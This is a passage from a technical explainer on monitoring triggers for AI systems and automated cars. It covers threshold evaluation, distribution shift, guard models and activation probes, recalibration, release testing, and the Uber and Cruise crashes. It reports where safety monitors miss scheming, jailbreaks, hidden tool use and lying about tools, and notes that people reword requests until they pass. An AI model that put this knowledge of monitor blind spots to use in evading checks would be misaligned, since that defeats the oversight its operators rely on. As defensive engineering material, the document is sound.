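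3. **Treat rare dangers separately.** An ordinary pilot may contain no dangerous episodes at all. Measure the recovery rate on staged dangerous episodes and the disruption rate on normal traffic, then combine them with the base rate. Suppose the trigger and its intervention prevent the harm in 60% of dangerous episodes and spoil 0.1% of harmless ones. If one episode in 10,000 is dangerous, the harm prevented must be at least 17 times as bad as a spoiled episode.

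4. **Compare with never intervening.** This is the baseline that decides whether to switch the trigger on. Include it even if everyone assumes that some trigger is better than none.

5. **Compare with random alarms at the same rate.** This shows whether the classifier contributes anything. In Vasudev and colleagues' test, Qwen answered 51% of questions correctly with the critic and 49% with equally frequent random interventions, compared with 57% when left alone. Beating random alarms is not enough, however. In *RESCUE*, a monitor with its score deliberately reversed also managed it.

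6. **Add a crude rule and a dummy intervention.** In *RESCUE*, stopping every run at step 168 cost almost nothing compared with never intervening, and so did far better than the hand-movement monitor. Xiao and colleagues had their agent look around again but hid what it saw. This rescued eight of the ten tasks that the real intervention rescued, so most of the benefit did not come from the new information.

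7. **Choose the threshold by outcome.** Try several thresholds on validation tasks, with "never raise an alarm" among them, and keep the one with the best total score. When the *RESCUE* researchers did this for eight combinations of monitor and response, five of the chosen thresholds produced no alarms at all on the test runs. It is also worth trying a rule against very early alarms, since blocking interventions in the first two steps recovered 2 to 3 points for Vasudev and colleagues' agents.

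8. **Confirm the result on new tasks.** The best of several thresholds will look better than it is on the tasks used to choose it. If the interval for the net benefit still includes zero, let the trigger record its alarms without acting on them, and try a gentler response before training a better classifier.

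## Keeping error rates valid after deployment

A trigger can pass every test and still fail months later because the data it receives in use have drifted from the data engineers used to set it. This is called distribution shift, and it is easy to overlook. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until somebody labels new cases.

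### What can change

| Change | Example | Effect on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Users start pasting in whole code repositories | Misses, false alarms or both can rise |
| Base rate | An attack campaign begins | Precision changes, but miss and false-alarm rates don't |
| Meaning of "dangerous" | A new policy forbids something the old one allowed | Scores stay the same, but some correct decisions become errors |
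| Update to the monitored system | A company replaces its chatbot's model | Scores move, and new dangers may appear |
| Update to the classifier | Engineers retrain it or edit its instructions | The old threshold may not suit the new scores |
| Adaptation | People reword requests until they pass | Misses rise while harmless traffic looks normal |

When a new policy changes what counts as "dangerous", the inputs and scores stay the same, so no statistical check on them can detect the change. The operator has to relabel the calibration set under the new policy and set the threshold again.

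A changed base rate is the easiest shift to misread. Here is the earlier trigger with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, checking a million actions at each of three base rates:

| Base rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 4,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 3,996 | 18.4% |

Operators who review only alarms can measure precision but not misses, so they may think a classifier is improving when it is getting worse. Suppose danger becomes ten times as common, from 1 in 10,000 cases to 1 in 1,000, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 50% because the new attacks are harder to recognize. Precision rises from 2.2% to 11%, but misses rise from 10 to 500 per million cases.

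### Interventions hide their own results

When a trigger blocks a command, nobody finds out what the command would have done. More effective interventions therefore make it harder to tell from the recorded outcomes whether the alarms were correct.

In the middle row of the table, suppose that 90% of interventions succeed. Of the 100 dangerous actions, interventions stop 81. The other 19 do harm, ten because the trigger missed them and nine because the intervention failed. An analyst who counts only actual harm would find that the trigger missed ten of 19 harmful actions, and would put the miss rate at 53% instead of 10%. Retraining on these outcomes would be worse, because the 81 prevented cases would count as harmless and the classifier would learn not to flag the kinds of danger it had recognized best.

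Reviewers can avoid this by judging the action itself, for example by reading the blocked command. Engineers can also replay the action in a sandbox, if they can reproduce the original conditions. Or they can let a small random share of alarms pass without intervention and observe the results. If the share is 2%, each of these cases represents 50 alarms. This method is acceptable only where the harm is small or reversible, so it suits spam better than shell commands.

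### Guard models and unfamiliar dangers

Most guard models have trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a danger they have never met. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own guards on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure they had left out. They also tried adding a novelty detector, which measures how far a conversation's internal representation lies from those of familiar harmless conversations. Every threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 1% on familiar harmless conversations. For guards based on a model with 9 billion parameters, the miss rates were:

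| Kind of failure | Guard alone | With novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful answers | 9% | 9% |
| Trying to control the user | 17% | 12% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 46% |
| Jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past safety measures) | 54% | 35% |
| Scheming | 63% | 52% |
| Hidden use of tools | 97% | 92% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 99% | 97% |
| Insecure code | 100% | 98% |

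The guard's average miss rate on the seven new kinds was 61%, compared with 55% for the combination. But the combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, whereas the guard alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the combination's rate to 7.6%, so fixing such false alarms takes little data once somebody has noticed them.

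Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the new kinds and tested them on the seventh. The more varied training data clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming but made little difference for most of the others.

A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input resembles its training data. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), classifiers based on word frequencies confidently labelled 72.2% of unfamiliar attacks harmless, because words absent from the training data had almost no weight. Mamba-130M, a small language model, caught 97.5% of the same attacks with a precision of 98.7%. But the test contained 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, so at that precision the model also flagged about 40 of the harmless prompts.

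### Probes and perception monitors

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. It needs very little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that detect malicious prompts were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets.

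Input length alone can break a probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, most of them code.

| Probe | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
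| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Highest single token (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens, so a short harmful request may barely affect the score when it sits among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest-scoring token for each of the probe's 20 heads avoids this. But a long prompt contains many more tokens that could score high by chance, just as a long session creates more chances for a false alarm when a trigger checks every step. Averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average works much better, both for catching harmful requests and for avoiding false alarms. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost.

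All four probes have similar results on short prompts, so a test on short prompts could not have shown which ones would fail. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

Robot monitors have the same weakness, as Römer and colleagues found when they changed the objects and their positions. Ward and colleagues also tested their monitor on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. To make the robot fail, they recolored the block or reduced its friction, and the monitor's score generally rose. They warn that a harmless change, such as a new background color, could raise the score too.

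### When the monitored model changes

A probe depends on one particular model's internal representation, which an update can change. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) measured how safety classifiers perform as their input embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) drift. Calibration error grew from 6.1% to 26.9%, and at the greatest drift only 36% of high-confidence predictions were correct. Average confidence could stay at 70–75% while balanced accuracy was 50–55%, barely better than guessing. The paper recommends retraining the classifier with every model update and checking it on labeled data.

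Sometimes a cheaper repair is enough. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites an experiment in which updates preserved the ranking of cases but moved the scores, so a threshold set for 5% false alarms no longer gave 5%. The paper describes two ways to set a new threshold without retraining the probe:

- Run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold on the new scores. This restores the false-alarm rate if the stored prompts still resemble harmless traffic.
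- Keep the threshold at the same rank in unlabeled traffic. If the old threshold flagged the top 0.5% of cases, the new one does too. This needs no labels, but it assumes that the traffic contains as much danger as before.

Neither method measures misses, so the operator should also store dangerous prompts and run both sets after every update. The area under the ROC curve is not a sufficient check because it does not depend on the threshold. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale when this area falls by at least five points, so a probe that ranks prompts as well as before but has a badly misplaced threshold would not count as stale.

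### Detecting a shift without labels

Operators can compare recent scores with a stored sample from calibration. Leong did this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Across four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, a monitor comparing the latest 100 scores raised its alarm about 40 cases after the shift on average.

The test was easy in one respect, because the traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only 12% of cases came from the new distribution, the monitor detected 55% of the shifts, after 1,421 cases on average. A CUSUM on the same scores detected all the shifts, after 88 cases on average.

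Variation in harmless traffic is a bigger problem. When Leong replaced uniform harmless traffic with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. The CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed traffic was 6.6% in one run and near 100% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

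A conformal test martingale makes the same comparison by betting, much like the e-processes that monitor a single episode. Here the bet is against the hypothesis that new scores still come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Each new score gets a p-value p from its rank among the calibration scores. If the calibration set still fits, all p-values are about equally likely. Leong's version multiplies the wealth by

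0.3 × p^(−0.7),

which averages 1 when p-values are evenly spread. An ordinary score with p = 0.5 roughly halves the wealth, and an extreme one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. Leong starts a new bet at every step, keeps the latest 50 running, and raises the alarm when any of them reaches 1,000 times its starting wealth. Four scores in a row with p = 0.01 are enough.

This test had false-alarm rates of 0% to 1% on unchanged traffic, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor. It detected every shift for two of the classifiers but only 57% to 77% of shifts for the other two, whose scores on harmless inputs varied more. The exact guarantee does not cover long streams that keep reusing one calibration set, so these rates are measured rather than guaranteed.

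An alarm from such a test means that the calibration set may no longer represent the data seen in deployment. It does not show whether the trigger has become worse, and the absence of an alarm does not prove that the error rates still hold. When Leong used only harmful prompts that a classifier had already misclassified as harmless, the monitor of that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 tests, because their scores resembled those of harmless prompts. Comparing the scores with those of a different classifier can reveal some of these cases.

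A second model that estimates whether each verdict is correct can also partly substitute for labels. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the most consistent methods judged verdicts on unfamiliar datasets 10 to 26 percentage points more accurately than trusting the guard did. The second model can also miss some kinds of errors, so its estimates are better for choosing which verdicts people review than for replacing the review.

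### Reweighting the calibration set

If the mix of inputs has changed in a known way, weighted conformal prediction can correct the threshold. Each calibration episode gets the weight

w = density of its input in the new data / density in the old data.

The threshold is the lowest score for which the episodes scoring at or below it make up at least 1 − α of the total weight, including the new episode's own weight in the total.

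Suppose the calibration set contains 900 short and 100 long harmless sessions, and the threshold gives false alarms in 2% of the short ones and 32% of the long ones. The overall false alarm rate is 5%. If half of all sessions are now long, the same threshold gives 17%. To match the new mix, short sessions get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and long ones 0.5/0.1 = 5. A higher threshold, exceeded by 1% of short sessions and 9% of long ones, brings the weighted rate back to 5% (ignoring the new session's weight, which matters little here). Because the weights are unequal, the 1,000 sessions give only about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones.

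The method assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that a given input is as likely to be dangerous as before. It also needs calibration examples of every kind of input, since no weight can make up for a missing kind. The density ratio must be known or well estimated, which is difficult for text. The usual approach is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and convert its output into a ratio.

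In Leong's test, this estimate failed for three of four safety classifiers. Their embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which made the old and new inputs perfectly separable. Every calibration example therefore got the same minimum weight, so the weighting had no effect. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped. For Llama Guard, it raised the share of cases whose true label was in the predicted set from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the 90% target. But a set containing both "harmful" and "harmless" always includes the true label, and Leong did not measure how often the method returned this uninformative set. Also, all the new examples were harmful while the calibration examples were harmless, which violates the method's main assumption.

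### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It moves the limit α after every labeled case:

new α = α + γ × (target − error).

To control false alarms, the operator applies this to harmless episodes, with an error of 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how fast the threshold reacts. Here is an example with a target of 5%, γ = 0.01 and a calibration set of 999 harmless episodes:

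| Harmless episode | α | Rank of the threshold | Result | Change in α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 950 | No alarm | +0.05 |
| 2 | 5.05% | 950 | No alarm | +0.05 |
| 3 | 5.10% | 949 | False alarm | −0.95 |
| 4 | 4.15% | 959 | False alarm | −0.95 |
| 5 | 3.20% | 968 | No alarm | +0.05 |

One false alarm cancels the effect of 19 quiet episodes on α, so α settles only when one harmless episode in 20 raises an alarm. Adding up the changes in α shows that the number of false alarms above the target equals the total fall in α divided by γ. The trigger stops firing once α falls to zero, so α can't fall much below that. The false-alarm rate over the first 1,000 harmless episodes is therefore at most 5.6%, however the data change.

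This limits only the average. Six false alarms in a row at the start would push α below zero and switch the trigger off for the next 16 harmless episodes and any dangerous ones in the meantime. Operators should therefore cap the threshold, even though this gives up the guarantee.

The method also needs labels quickly. This is often feasible for false alarms, because reviewers can judge each alarm and count nearly everything else as harmless. Controlling misses requires finding the dangerous cases that raised no alarm, which may take weeks or never happen. If those labels arrive weeks late, the method would be adjusting α to conditions that no longer exist.

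### Releasing a new version

Changing the classifier, the threshold or the instructions to a language-model reviewer creates a new trigger, which needs testing before release. The new version runs first on stored test cases and then in shadow deployment, where it scores live traffic while the old version still controls interventions.

Reviewers then need to label only the cases on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the old version flags 4,090 of a million actions, the new one flags 3,000, and 2,500 actions are flagged by both. Then 1,590 are flagged only by the old version and 500 only by the new one. If 5 of the 1,590 and 12 of the 500 are dangerous, the new version catches seven more dangerous actions with 1,097 fewer false alarms. But shadow deployment can't show how users or agents would react to the new interventions. The old version also cuts some sessions short, so the new one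 never scores what would have followed.

A staged release tests reactions to the new version of the classifier by giving it control of 1% of sessions, then 10%, then all. Assigning each user or session to a single version prevents an agent from retrying a refused action under the other one. A 1% stage with 10,000 actions would reveal a doubling of the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, since there would be about 80 false alarms instead of 40. But if 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, the stage would contain only about one dangerous action, so seeing no misses would be little evidence that the miss rate is low.

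In routine audits, operators can plant known dangerous test cases in the live system to check whether they still reach the classifier and raise an alarm. If they plant 59 cases and all raise an alarm, the failure rate on such cases is below 5% with 95% confidence. Operators can also review random samples of traffic that raised no alarm. They will find few dangers per hour of work this way, but they may find kinds that nobody thought to plant.

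To be able to roll back, the operator has to keep the old classifier, threshold, instructions and calibration set together, because an old classifier with a new threshold is an untested trigger. If the monitored model has also changed, the old probe may not work on it, and the operator has to restore both the old model and the probe. It helps to decide beforehand what error levels will lead to a rollback, such as twice the usual false-alarm rate or two missed test cases in a day.

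One such number can be how often the system reaches a built-in limit. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to the coding agent Codex's automatic reviewer, the software interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten within a recent window. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three particular actions in a row would all raise one about once in 16 million times. In practice, false alarms cluster because an agent may retry what the reviewer refused, but a jump in interrupted turns just after a release would still be a good reason to restore the previous version and investigate.

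## What automated driving shows

Automated cars record many times a second what their software detects and decides, so investigators can often find the exact point where a trigger failed. In one American crash the alarm came too late, and in another a correct alarm set off the wrong intervention.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

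| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Nothing |
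| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Recognized an emergency and waited |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Radar detected the woman from more than 100 m away, and the system tracked her until the crash but failed to predict where she was going. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual supplement to the investigation, explains that the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so the object seemed to be standing still. Once an object had kept the same class long enough to build up a new history, the software assumed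 that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It had no such goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and in any case it never classified her as a pedestrian.

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the system did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. Rules that require several high scores in a row can be reset in the same way.

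The one-second wait, which Uber called action suppression, began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. During the wait, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber had introduced the wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the danger remained after one second, the car braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within those two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

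### How much the wait mattered

The recorded speeds show how late the alarm was. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and the car needed about 41 m to stop from 71 km/h. It was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the collision. To stop in time, the software therefore had to recognize the emergency within about 3.4 seconds of the first detection. It took 4.4 seconds, so the trigger was already about a second late when the wait began.

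Removing only the wait would not have saved the woman. With 1.2 seconds left, the car could no longer stop within its limits, so the software would have sounded the alert a second earlier and still not braked hard. If Uber had also allowed hard braking to soften a collision, the car would have hit her at roughly 56 km/h instead of 63, because the brakes would have built up so slowly. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on build-up to 20 m/s² per second. With that change as well, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h, which leaves about a third of the energy. (These estimates ignore the gentle slowing that was already under way for a turn.)

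The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. In 17 of them, the factory system slowed the car enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h. This suggests that an ordinary production system, braking 1.4 seconds before impact, could have made a large difference. But Volvo assumed perfect sensors and chose the variations itself, so the result can't be read as an 85% success rate.

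Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. That version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Uber was testing its own fix on the crash that prompted it, so the result is little evidence of how the software would perform at other crossings.

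### The operator as the last safeguard

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. The NTSB did not name the software as the probable cause, but in its findings it criticized Uber for not managing the risks created by the software's limitations.

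This ordering makes sense for a test program, where developmental software is expected to fail and the operator is there to catch its failures. The operator had a clear view of the pedestrian for at least 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. For someone judging the trigger, however, the operator is part of the intervention. Uber's software left the hardest emergencies to her, so the whole system could be no more reliable than her attention.

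The operator's attention was poor, and Uber was unlikely to notice. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the center console, and her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. But managers usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported a problem, and the company could not say how many checks it had made. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

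The trigger would have given even a good operator little help. The software gave no signal when the one-second wait began, and its alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use.

Such an alert has to come early enough for a person to respond. The engineering firm Exponent summarized research on human response times for an investigation of a later crash, published in the robotaxi company Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). Attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. A one-second wait is therefore too short for a driver who first notices the danger when it begins.

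In Volvo's simulation, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. At the hardest braking the road allowed, about 9 m/s², the brakes had to engage about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop the car in time, so the driver had about 1.4 seconds to respond. A driver expecting trouble might have braked in time, but a surprised one would not have. Warnings alone are a weak intervention at this speed, which is a reason to let the car brake by itself.

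These response times come from people who were already driving. Someone supervising an automated car may first have to look up and work out what is happening. In one undramatic handover on the Tempe trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the operator took control three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. If three seconds is typical, most emergencies leave too little time for a handover.

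After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. The camera system is another trigger, intended to keep the driver ready to intervene.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were crossing an intersection side by side. The Nissan hit a pedestrian who had stopped in its lane and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately, the Cruise car started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 m.

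Cruise hired Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash, and blacked out many details in the public version of the report. Koopman (2024) reworked the same material into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew harsher conclusions. The crash involved two separate triggers, one for emergency braking and one for deciding what to do after a collision.

The automated car sent its brake command too late to avoid hitting the pedestrian, but how much time it had depends on where the count starts. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that this was also the last moment at which a brake command could have prevented contact, so the car had zero seconds to respond after she landed. It sent the command 0.53 seconds after her landing and was still doing 30 km/h when it struck her. If the count starts when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before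 the second impact, the car had about 2.1 seconds to send the command and took 2.65.

Koopman prefers the earlier starting point. The car had been tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked only whether either would enter the car's path. Exponent concluded that the second impact might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, since a car that had braked any earlier would have stopped further back. Exponent's claim about human drivers is more convincing, since a driver who needed two seconds to respond and another 1.1 seconds to brake would have been too late.

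The software also lost track of the pedestrian, classifying her only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. A cruder check finally triggered the brakes when it detected something occupying the road ahead, without having to identify the object. In Tempe, by contrast, the software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

### A correct alarm and the wrong response

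The second trigger worked at first. The car registered the collision and braked to a halt 1.78 seconds after impact. The software then had to select whether to stay put or pull over, based on where the car had been hit. It determined the point of impact from the object's position just before the collision. The pedestrian lay so low and close that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, off to one side. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, a less serious kind that called for pulling over.

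The mistake would have been harmless without a second error. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover would normally end, but the edge of that lane was marked incorrectly on the map, so the car kept driving and reached 12 km/h.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented the dragging. The collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so Exponent ruled out the unstable classification of the pedestrian as a cause. The alarm was correct, so a benchmark that counted detected collisions would have scored it as a success, even though the intervention put her in more danger.

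The car stood still for only about 0.05 seconds before moving again. Cruise's remote staff, who could see through the car's cameras, connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. Waiting for them would have blocked a lane for a while. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

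A third trigger finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body made the wheels slip, and the software registered a fault in the car's movement and stopped it without detecting that somebody was underneath. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 m. Simple checks like this need few resources and can catch failures that nobody has thought to train a classifier on.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), it said the updated software would have kept the car where it was. It also said the circumstances were so rare that it needed about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations to find out when the problem could recur. Testing the intervention on typical collisions would probably not have revealed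 the problem either.

### Braking for no reason

Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes without cause can get hit from behind. Cruise had to recall its software again in August 2024 because of this risk. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (Vehicle Safety Recalls, 2024), a copy of the official record, lists 1,194 vehicles that might brake unexpectedly when another vehicle or a cyclist approached from the rear. The harm from a false alarm depends on who is following, so this is about the worst time for one.

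How often this happens is much harder to establish. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. One would expect this from a fleet that brakes too readily, but also from a cautious fleet in city traffic. The totals don't show how many of the 25 followed a false alarm.

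Uber's experience after the crash suggests that its wait had little benefit. Uber shortened the wait in steps while watching for side effects, then removed it, and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. By then, however, it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, down from up to 72 km/h before, and only on a single one-mile loop, so the result may not hold on faster roads.

In May 2024, the US regulator NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires new light vehicles to have forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the car must brake at any forward speed above 10 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian is imminent. A car that relied on its driver to brake in emergencies, as Uber's did, would not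 comply.

The standard's performance tests include one with a vehicle ahead and one with a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), an amendment issued that November, corrected an error in the pedestrian scenario and clarified the rules for warning lights and sounds.

Track tests can show that a trigger reacts to an obvious danger, but they can't establish that false alarms are rare. By the rule of three, testers need about 300,000 miles without needless braking to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once per 100,000 miles. Only a fleet in normal use covers such distances.

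The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, has asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. In January 2025, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) postponed the amendment's effective date. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, reported in April that carmakers had until September 1, 2029 to comply, but that the lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration had left them unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

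### Checking a car's plans against its stated reasons

Some newer driving models write a short explanation before each maneuver, such as "change lanes to the left because the vehicle ahead is slow". A monitor can compare this explanation, which Uber's and Cruise's software did not provide, with the planned path. A mismatch may mean that something is wrong. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested the idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA that produces an explanation together with a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

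Researchers collected 150 pairs, each with a driving path and an explanation, in a simulator built from real drives, and labeled them by hand. In 50 pairs the explanation was unusable, mostly because it described something that wasn't there, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. In 26 of the other 100, the path contradicted the explanation.

Their best monitor gives a judge, usually a language model, the explanation, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. Without the lane, a car following a bend to the right can look as if it were disobeying an instruction to move left. The table shows how well this monitor found the 26 mismatches with four different judges, and how a simple monitor without a judge compared:

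| Judge | Precision | Recall | False alarms among matching pairs | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed rules) | 41% | 35% | 18% | 0.002 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 51% | 88% | 30% | 0.10 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59% | 88% | 22% | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 81% | 9% | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 81% | 5% | Not measured |

The driving model makes a new plan ten times a second, so a monitor that checks every plan has 0.1 seconds for each. Of the judges timed, only Jev comes close, because it returns probabilities instead of writing out its reasoning. Jev still exceeds the limit slightly more than half the time, and the measured times don't include preparing the input. With DeepSeek, a car at 50 km/h would travel 52 m before the verdict arrived, and the driving model would have replaced the plan 37 times. Yu, Feng and Elbaum point out that checking every plan may be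 unnecessary, since successive plans overlap by several seconds.

False alarms are as big an obstacle as speed. At ten checks a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every two seconds of normal driving. False alarms could be much rarer in practice, since the researchers picked varied scenes instead of typical ones, and errors on nearly identical plans tend to occur together. Requiring two flags in a row raised the Qwen monitor's precision from 58% to 88% but lowered its recall from 88% to 60%.

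A mismatch also doesn't always mean that the path is unsafe. Of the 100 pairs with usable explanations, nine had an unsafe path, and the monitor flagged seven of them with every judge. It also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe ones, depending on the judge. With only nine unsafe cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. A simple monitor that raised an alarm whenever another road user was within two seconds' reach flagged four of the nine unsafe paths and 33 of the safe ones, so reading the explanations did help detect unsafe paths.

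Coverage is also a problem, because eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set came with unusable explanations, for which a mismatch means little. A monitor restricted to usable explanations would have caught seven of the 17, and it would have needed a way to tell which explanations were usable, which people judged in this study. The study used recorded plans, and nobody has yet shown that braking or replanning in response to these alarms makes the car safer.

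### Where the chain broke, and how often it breaks

In terms of the accounting identity, the Tempe crash was a failure to detect the danger in time, not a failure of coverage, since the sensors had tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds. The intervention was also weak, because even with a somewhat earlier alarm, the system would have been barred from braking hard and the operator wouldn't have been looking. In San Francisco, late detection contributed to the first impact, but the intervention alone caused the dragging. For the monitor of driving explanations, coverage and false alarms seem to be the tightest limits, and speed is nearly as limiting for the most accurate judges.

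Crash investigations can't show how often such failures happen, because they begin with a crash and so cover almost none of the misses that caused no harm. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The software must have mishandled some of these people before, and either an operator stepped in or the person was not in the way. Those cases would have revealed the fault without a death, but they don't appear in a list of crashes.

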